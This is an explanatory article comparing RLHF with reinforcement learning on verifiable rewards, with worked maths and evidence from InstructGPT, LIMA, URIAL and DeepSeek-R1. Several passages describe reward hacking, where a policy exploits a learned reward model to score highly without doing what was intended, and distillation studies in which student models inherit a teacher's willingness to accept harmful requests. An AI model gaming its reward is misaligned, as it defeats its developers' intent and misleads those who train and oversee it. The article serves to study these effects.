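# Does RLHF remain foundational for useful, conversational language models as reasoning training grows?

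## What do human feedback and reasoning training each reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a separate model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that this predictor scores highly. OpenAI applied the method to its text predictor GPT-3 and published the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. ChatGPT followed later that year and made the method famous, and for a time people used "RLHF" loosely for everything developers did to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

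Since late 2024, developers have used another kind of reinforcement learning for a growing share of training. OpenAI's o1 and, from January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 write out long reasoning before they answer. They learned to do this largely on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check, so no person has to judge the attempts. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its success on hard problems raises the question of whether human feedback is still foundational for useful conversational models or whether developers could now leave it out. Much of the disagreement stems from what each method rewards.

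### From base model to assistant

Every assistant begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) until it assigns sensible probabilities to whatever might come next, so it responds to a prompt by continuing the text. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's terms.

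Both replies contain the fact, but they differ in manner because of post-training, all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Tülu 3 went through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate RLHF's contribution.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If $x$ is a prompt, $y^*$ an example answer and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, training minimises

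$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right).$$

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example, given the tokens before it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write such examples and compiled about 13,000 training prompts. Imitation teaches a model to reply to a question instead of continuing it. But it supplies only one target text per prompt and doesn't show the model which of two acceptable answers is better or which answers to avoid.

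Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge found better. It relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write or define one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

A reward model turns these comparisons into a score. Developers typically take a language model and give it a small final layer that outputs a single number $r$ for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. As Lambert derives it, each answer has a hidden strength $e^{r}$, and the chance that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is $i$'s share of the two strengths:

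$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by the judge. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the preferred answer beats the rejected one. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of competing answers. This allowed Ouyang and colleagues to shift their scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

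A reward model's score estimates a judgement on which people differ. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the contractors hired as labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers left out of it with 69.6%. The small drop suggests little overfitting to particular labelers, though all of them were hired through the same channels. The researchers stated that the procedure captures the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than any broader notion of human values. The labelers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted.

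In the last step the language model becomes a policy, the term for a model in training by reinforcement learning. It generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. People take no direct part here: the 31,000 prompts in this stage of InstructGPT's training came without any human labels. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

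The first term is the average score $r_\phi(x,y)$ of the policy's answers to prompts drawn from the dataset $D$. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures this drift as the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

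The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences. It learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy that moves far enough from them can produce text that scores highly but that no one would like. This is reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert calls the penalty the main defence against such over-optimisation and treats the problem as inherent in all preference-based training. Ouyang and colleagues added a further term that kept training the policy on ordinary text, to limit losses on standard language tasks, and their labelers clearly preferred the finished models' answers to GPT-3's.

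Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It scores an answer as $\beta\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ and trains the policy to give the preferred answer in each recorded pair the higher score.

### Replacing the learned reward with a check

RLVR keeps the loop of generating, scoring and updating, but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or rule that checks an answer. Lambert contrasts two prompts. A request to explain opportunity cost in economics has no definitive answer, so scoring a reply means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness. A request for the sum of all primes below 20 has the answer 77, and a short script can extract the final number from the model's reply, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's function on inputs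 with known results. Some developers give full reward only if every test passes, while others give partial credit.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the two objectives side by side in the same notation. For RLVR the policy first produces a thinking trace $z$, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, and then the answer $y$, and training maximises

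$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}$ equals 1 when the answer matches the known result $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, so the objective is the expected share of correct answers. The trace $z$ does not appear inside the brackets, so the policy can write anything in the trace, and training reinforces whatever tends to come before a correct answer. Thinking traces do not require a verifier, though. A developer can also have a model reason first and then score its reply with a reward model, as Bhaskar and colleagues went on to do.

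This objective also omits the drift penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* that developers of single-turn mathematics training usually set $\beta$ to zero, because a policy has much less room to exploit an exact check than a learned score. He adds that some have brought the penalty back for tasks in which a model acts over many steps, mainly to keep training stable.

Exact checks also let developers run reinforcement learning for much longer. By Lambert's count, DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on it for R1, roughly 5% of what it used to pretrain the underlying model. The Allen Institute trained its December 2025 model, Olmo 3.1 Think, this way for about four weeks on roughly 200 GPUs.

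### Four answers to one question

A numerical example shows how the signals differ. Suppose the policy produces four answers to the question about primes below 20. The first is correct and clear, listing the primes and adding them to get 77. The second has the same clear layout but is wrong, because it counts 1 as a prime and gives 78. The third is correct but rambling, with false starts and repetitions before it reaches 77. The fourth is wrong and rambling, and gives 78.

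Suppose too that the training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for an earlier mathematics model. Older practice, including InstructGPT's, relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO removes that network, as *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, explains, and compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

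$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $M$ is the number of answers in the group. The definition of $\sigma$ follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model. Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

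The verifier scores the four answers 1, 0, 1 and 0, following the rule that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out for GRPO on questions with a known answer. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. If a reward model gave the same answers made-up scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation would be √2.5, or about 1.58.

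| Answer | Verifier's reward | Advantage | Reward model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.26 |
| Wrong and clear | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.63 |
| Correct and rambling | 1 | +1 | −1 | −0.63 |
| Wrong and rambling | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.26 |

The verifier gives the rambling route to 77 the same +1 as the clear one, so training pushes the policy towards both. The verifier also doesn't check the working, so an answer that reached 77 through two errors that cancelled out would receive the same reward.

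Training with this reward model pushes the policy towards a clear wrong answer and away from a rambling correct one. The reward model combines correctness and clarity into a single score, in which correctness is worth one point and clarity three, so the clear wrong answer scores two points higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that judges would choose the wrong answer. Judges who know the answer is 77 would presumably not choose the wrong one, but judges might if the question were harder or they had less time to check.

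The reward model in the example gives rambling answers lower scores, but real judges often favour longer answers. These can look more thorough to someone reading quickly, which Lambert says is why preference training tends to make models wordier.

A verifier's signal also disappears when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the formula gives each correct answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A single correct answer out of four gets +1.73, while three correct answers out of four get +0.58 each. Many developers keep mainly problems that the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time, and the Olmo 3 team dropped groups whose answers all received the same reward and refilled the batch, as Lambert describes. A reward model can still score four correct answers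 differently, so a preference signal can keep shaping how the policy explains its solutions after it has mastered a kind of question and the verifier's signal is gone.

Dividing by the standard deviation also causes a problem with preference rewards. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 would produce the same advantages as the scores in the table, so GRPO can strongly reinforce some responses over others even when the reward model scores them almost equally.

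The advantage is only part of the update. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big),$$

averaged over prompts, where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the answer. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far in one update. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so the false starts in the rambling correct answer receive the same +1 as the addition that gave 77. The factor $1/|y_i|$ divides by the answer's length. In a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens each token therefore bears a tenth of the penalty that it would bear in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and the algorithm is lenient towards long failures. Some developers average over all tokens in the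 batch instead, to remove this bias.

One way to address the gaps in both signals is to add the rewards together, but the verifier's reward needs enough weight. In the example, an unweighted sum gives totals of 3, 1, 0 and −2, so the clear wrong answer still beats the rambling correct one. A verifier weight above 2 reverses that order. With a weight of 3, the totals are 5, 1, 2 and −2 and the advantages are +1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and −1.4, which rank the answers as most readers would. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula sets that scale only to predict choices between answers, without accounting for how much correctness should count.

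Developers also use verifiers to check more than correctness. They reward a properly marked thinking trace or an extractable final answer, and penalise switching languages mid-trace. A program can test these things, along with explicit instructions such as a paragraph limit, but it cannot test in the same way whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it.

### What "foundational" could mean

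Lambert gives each training method a different role. SFT teaches format and lays the base for following instructions. Preference training mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. RLVR improves performance on tasks where a program can verify the result. He adds that reasoning models trained with RLVR "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

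Lambert argues at length that describing the effect of human feedback as "mostly style" should not make it sound less important. He compares how two Tülu 3 70B models explain RLHF, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT model writes four paragraphs. The DPO model gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points and headed lists of applications and challenges. Unlike the comparison between Llama and Tülu, this one isolates the preference stage, but it uses a single prompt, and a reader could reasonably prefer the plainer answer. Lambert's wider point is that presentation affects whether people can use the information a model provides. He also concedes that developers have often taken this too far, raising scores on chat benchmarks while making models worse at mathematics and coding.

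The division is a simplification, because training runs mix verifiers, reward models and written criteria. Lambert himself calls the clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR "pedagogical, but in practice rare".

His sentence about reasoning models is a claim about use. He doesn't cite a source, but he has built open models and knows their recipes first-hand, and readers can check the claim against developers' technical reports. Calling RLHF foundational can also mean that no model becomes a good conversational partner without it. A single convincing counterexample would refute this, and many people believed they had one in 2023, when the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular. Or it can mean that RLHF measurably improves the result. Testing that requires a controlled comparison of the same model with and without the preference stage, using judges who don't share the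 reward model's biases.

People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one settles little about the others. A team may keep a training stage out of habit after it has stopped helping, and a stage may help even if other methods could achieve the same effect. Lambert also moves between the claims. He says RLHF and related methods are hard to do without, which sounds like a claim of necessity, but his argument is that they benefit developers for whom absolute performance matters. Distillation makes the claims even harder to separate, because a student model that learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers can pick up the manner of a preference-trained teacher without training on preference data itself.

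"Human feedback" also has a strict and a wide sense. In the strict sense, people must have made the judgements from which the reward derives, as InstructGPT's contractors did. DPO on human comparisons counts, because the definition depends on who judged, not on which algorithm used the judgements. Example answers written for SFT and the answer keys behind a mathematics verifier do not count, even if people wrote them, because they provide a target rather than a judgement of which of the model's attempts is better. In the wide sense, better called preference-based training, the term covers any training on judgements of open-ended quality, including those made by another language model, which may write an assessment or work through a list of criteria before it gives a score.

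Lambert observes that RLHF takes its name from human comparisons, although much of the feedback today comes from AI. If RLHF includes training on AI feedback, his claim that reasoning models still depend on large amounts of RLHF could hold even for a developer that no longer pays people to compare answers.

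## Can a model become a good conversationalist without feedback training?

The historical case for RLHF comes largely from the InstructGPT experiment, in which Ouyang and colleagues compared RLHF with two simpler ways of turning GPT-3 into an assistant. The first was a prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make the base model follow instructions when placed before a request, and the team kept the text with the highest reward-model score. The second was SFT on the contractors' example answers. RLHF added a reward model and reinforcement learning to SFT.

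The contractors then judged answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They liked the RLHF models most, followed by the SFT model, the prompted model and the base model. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answer to the base model's 85% of the time and to the prompted model's 71% of the time. They preferred it to the answer from the SFT model of the same size, the team's standard baseline, 73.4% of the time. Small differences between these figures mean little, because InstructGPT should have beaten the prompted model more often than it beat the stronger SFT model. Training mattered more than size, since the contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the base model with 175 billion.

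Only the win rate against SFT isolates what feedback added, and it is evidence that feedback helped, not that it was necessary. The SFT model already followed instructions better than GPT-3 did, and InstructGPT still lost about a quarter of the comparisons with it. InstructGPT also had rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the example answers, and its training took about 12 times as much computation. With the same resources, a team might have narrowed the gap by using more and better examples. On the other hand, the researchers used reward-model scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so the baseline already had some benefit from preference data. The experiment is also better evidence about single requests than about conversation, because only 8.4% of the customer prompts were chat and most asked for a piece of writing, an answer or some ideas.

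How well imitation worked also depended heavily on the examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. Both did worse than the SFT model trained on the contractors' far smaller set.

### A thousand good examples

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the idea of a small, careful example set much further in *LIMA*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 65B by SFT on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They collected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

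Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers closely and judged half excellent and six failures.

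From this they argued for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which format to use with people, out of the many it has already learned. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. In tests on a 7B model, using 16 times as many examples brought no improvement, while filtering them for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

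LIMA gave acceptable answers to most single requests without an RLHF stage, which is a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim that RLHF is necessary. It doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing. LIMA and DaVinci003 came from different base models, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of pretraining quality and post-training method, and the study didn't test LIMA with an added preference stage. The researchers described LIMA as less robust than commercial products and said an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could lead to a weak answer.

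In six of ten live chats, LIMA failed to follow the user within three exchanges. Retraining the model from the start with 30 example dialogues added to the original 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten chats are a small sample, but the size of the change suggests that the model mostly lacked examples of dialogue rather than feedback on it.

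LIMA also relied on more human judgement than its description suggests. For the Stack Exchange portion, the researchers took the top answers and required a score of at least 10 from the site's voters. They drew the short stories from highly upvoted posts. They also chose the final version of the model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts. People's preferences therefore decided much of what the model imitated, although this isn't RLHF because no reward came from the votes.

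### Three examples in a prompt

If post-training mostly selects a format, a prompt might select it without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first looked for direct evidence that post-training changes little. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's next token. On average, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

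The measurement is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the percentages make it seem. At every position, the base model continued text that the chat model had begun, so the test shows how easily it can keep up an assistant's manner, not whether it would adopt one on its own. A few tokens can also decide an answer. In a 200-token reply, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and if one of them is "cannot", the reply may become a refusal.

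Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three example exchanges. GPT-4 graded helpfulness, clarity and other qualities from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's SFT-tuned version. The base model Llama-2-70b scored 4.74, against 4.67 for its RLHF-trained version, although its URIAL answers were about a third shorter. The smaller Llama-2-7b scored slightly lower with URIAL than after RLHF, 4.33 against 4.47. The researchers advised against replacing training with URIAL everywhere, and said models may still need training for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

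URIAL performed less well when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers to an opening request and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Base model | URIAL, opening request | Tuned version, opening request | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned version, follow-up |
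|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL worked unusually well with Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study. The strongest models trail their tuned versions by a wide margin on follow-ups, partly because the URIAL prompt shows only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues wrote two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

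They also found that much of URIAL's success came from how the model chose its tokens. With no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening requests when it always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. URIAL raised this only to 7.00. The tuned version scored about 8 and kept its quality under almost any sampling settings, so training improved reliability as well as the score.

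Scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. However, adding three examples chosen by a search to URIAL's own three brought Llama-3.1-8B to 7.81 on opening requests, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. The search used MT-Bench scores to pick its examples, so the result overstates how well the method works. The tuned models in these tests had different kinds of post-training, so the gap shows the value of changing a model's weights but not how much of that change required feedback.

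Later work has questioned the hypothesis itself. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared 1,000 LIMA examples with 1,000 task-specific examples and found the task-specific ones far better for school mathematics and multi-step questions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that a base model with only the superficial part of alignment added could match a fully aligned one on safety, but not on mathematics or truthfulness. The dispute is partly about what the hypothesis means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have variously meant that a model needs few examples, few changed parameters or only a good prompt, and that these may not be the same phenomenon.

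The dispute matters less to whether RLHF is necessary than it first appears. A model could learn its format from very little data and still need feedback to determine which format people want. Another may need thousands of examples to improve at mathematics but no preference data to hold a conversation.

### Whose preferences are in the examples?

A developer can skip RLHF and still depend on another developer's use of it. If an existing assistant trained with RLHF writes the SFT answers, they will have the tone, structure and caution that its training rewarded. The new model learns these by imitation, without comparisons or a reward model. The developer can truthfully describe its method as SFT only, but the method might not have worked if no one had used RLHF.

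Training on another model's outputs was a common way to build open assistants in 2023. Alpaca, for example, learned from 52,000 examples that its developers had generated with an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that such imitation improved a model's style, persona and adherence to instructions but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations from the originals. The paper concluded that anyone with an equally good base model could copy another company's assistant without paying for annotation. Conversational manner, the quality people most often credit to RLHF, was therefore among the easiest qualities to copy.

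A student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences even from examples that don't seem to express any. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of teacher models that held contrasting preferences about demographic groups. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of several ordinary task datasets, none of which asked for opinions. Student models then trained on these answers. The students' preferences differed in the same direction as their teachers' for every dataset, demographic attribute and student model in the experiment.

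*Imprinting* (2026) concludes that distillation can shift a student's behaviour, and its design gave the teacher even less opportunity to show its attitudes. One teacher accepted harmful requests and another avoided them. The researchers gave both the same science and mathematics questions and kept only correct answers, so the students saw no harmful requests or refusals. Neither study tested whether a student inherits a teacher's helpfulness in conversation, but both give reason not to assume that model-written SFT data is free of the writer's preferences just because the subject is neutral.

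URIAL has the same problem on a smaller scale. Lin and colleagues adapted their general instructions from those for Llama-2-chat. They rewrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 because people find that style appealing, and suggested that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from a reward model trained on human feedback. GPT-4, which was also trained with RLHF, graded most of the results. The experiment shows that a base model can imitate an assistant's style when given three examples, but other developers had already used human feedback to work out what that style should be.

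This objection applies less to LIMA, because people wrote its forum answers for one another. LIMA also beat a 65B version of Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many examples, so a model doesn't need an assistant's text to become a reasonable assistant. But the researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves a few months after ChatGPT's release, and presumably had some idea of what a helpful assistant sounded like.

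However, borrowed preferences show only that an SFT-only model may have benefited from RLHF, which doesn't mean people needed RLHF to find a good style. Skilled writers and editors explained things clearly long before reward models existed. An assistant's answers mainly give a developer a large, cheap supply of writing in that style, on any subject the developer chooses.

### What comparisons can teach

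Even perfect examples don't show a model which of its own usual answers to avoid.

Suppose a model answers a medical question in three ways. Half the time it gives a plain, correct explanation (A). It gives an equally good explanation built on an analogy (B) 30% of the time, and an explanation that cites an invented study (C) the other 20%. Treat each answer as a single choice $k$ with a score $z_k$ and a probability $\pi_k$ proportional to $e^{z_k}$. One small step of SFT on an example of A changes the scores in proportion to

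$$\Delta z_k \;\propto\; \mathbf{1}\{k=A\}-\pi_k,$$

which gives +0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.2 for C. Training lowers the good alternative more than the bad one, simply because the model used it more often. The invented study even becomes more likely relative to the analogy.

Now suppose a judge compares A with C and prefers A. For this pair, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

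The difference between the two logarithms depends only on $z_A-z_C$, so a training step raises A's score, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. In a real model the answers share parameters, so changing one score also affects others, but the training signal still specifically targets the invented study.

With enough examples of A, SFT would eventually stop the model from giving C on this question. Preventing invented studies on new questions is harder, because the examples never show one marked as bad. Someone writing examples may not know that the model invents studies, but someone ranking several of its answers will probably notice. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of this kind, between answers from the team's own SFT models. Lambert similarly says in his lecture that SFT often teaches a model to repeat specific sequences of tokens, while preference training adjusts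 the answer as a whole.

Human-written examples can also contain facts that the model never learned. SFT trains the model to state those facts anyway, which may teach it to make up others. When judges instead compare answers that the model wrote itself, they choose among things it can already produce, and if they check the facts, they can favour an answer that admits ignorance.

Two experiments from 2026 isolate the value of the rejected answer, though neither used the trained model's own attempts. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) paired answers from a 4-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one, so nobody had to label the pairs. SFT on the preferred answers made two 8-billion-parameter models worse at almost every task, while preference training on the same pairs improved them. SFT was at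 a disadvantage because it trained the stronger models to copy a weaker one, but the result shows that training on a comparison can move a model towards better answers than either of the two compared.

*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) avoids that handicap. It compares a model trained by SFT on genuine reasoning traces from several teacher models with one trained by DPO on the same traces, using synthetic traces as the rejected answers. The DPO model, which also saw the rejected traces, was better at reconstructing a teacher's reasoning, even for a family of teachers absent from its training. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the task was very different from conversation.

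Preference training seems to work best on a model that can already answer. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that SFT alone often brought a model meaningfully closer to people's preferences, and that on a large model, DPO without SFT often did no better than SFT alone. Researchers have also trained base models directly against a reward model, so an SFT stage isn't strictly necessary. Still, *Value Drifts* (2025) describes the usual order as SFT followed by preference training, for stability and better overall performance.

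It is harder to measure how much the second stage adds to a current chat model. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of SFT datasets, explains that each preference method needs its data in a different form, so researchers can't easily compare the methods on the same data. Some recipes also make the two stages hard to separate. In rejection sampling, a developer samples many answers to a prompt from the model, then runs ordinary SFT on the one that a reward model scores highest. The loss is the same as LIMA's, but the examples are the model's own answers, selected by a model trained on preferences.

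A developer who knows about a model's bad habit can often write training examples to correct it, as the LIMA team did with its 30 dialogues. Preference comparisons are most useful for habits that nobody anticipated, but they can also introduce new ones. For example, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

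## What does reasoning training on its own do to conversation and instruction following?

LIMA's developers left out the feedback stage and relied on examples. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek left out the examples as well, training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RLVR directly from a base model, with no SFT or reward model. R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics, but its output was hard to read and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make its reasoning assistant, R1, DeepSeek trained the same base model in four stages and published test scores for each. These scores show in unusual detail what reasoning training supplied and what the developers had to add.

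### Training on checkable answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. The team placed each problem in a fixed template that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering. The reward gave equal weight to two checks. One compared the answer with a known result or ran the code against tests, and the other checked that the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. The team avoided reward models at this stage because it had seen models in training exploit them during long runs.

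Training ran for 10,400 steps of GRPO, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length, and contained more checking of earlier work and more alternative approaches.

R1-Zero's faults follow from the same reward, which didn't depend on whether a person could read the trace. The base model had learned mainly from Chinese and English text, so R1-Zero sometimes mixed the two languages in one piece of reasoning. The team's longer paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero gave only the final result after the trace, so a student who wanted to understand the solution would have had to find it in the trace.

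The longer paper also tests the language problem on a 7-billion-parameter model. As reinforcement learning continued, the model's traces increasingly mixed languages. When the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, consistency stayed stable. Mathematics scores were about the same with this reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. A very simple program was enough to preserve language consistency, which the original reward didn't measure and RLVR had eroded.

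R1-Zero had no feedback stage, but its base model may have learned indirectly from other developers' feedback training. DeepSeek pretrained it on ordinary web pages and e-books, and found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The template also told the model to act as an assistant. R1-Zero is therefore a good test of what RLVR adds to a base model, but less certain evidence of how a model would behave if it had never seen an assistant's writing.

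### What each stage of R1 added

The first stage was a small round of SFT. The team sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", since users tend to find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warns that this style may lead people to trust the model too much. The DeepSeek papers call the resulting model Dev1.

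The team then ran a round of RLVR with the language reward, which produced Dev2. For the third stage, it ran SFT on the base model again, using about 800,000 examples, to produce Dev3. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning traces sampled from Dev2 and filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many came from the SFT data for DeepSeek-V3, the team's existing assistant.

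The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Verifiers scored the reasoning problems throughout. In the final 400 steps, the team added general requests and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the text after the reasoning trace, to interfere less with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the trace as well.

The team used DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, to compare answers for helpfulness. They ran each comparison four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. This part of the last stage was therefore preference-based training, but not RLHF in the strict sense. People contributed more directly to R1 by rewriting and checking examples for SFT.

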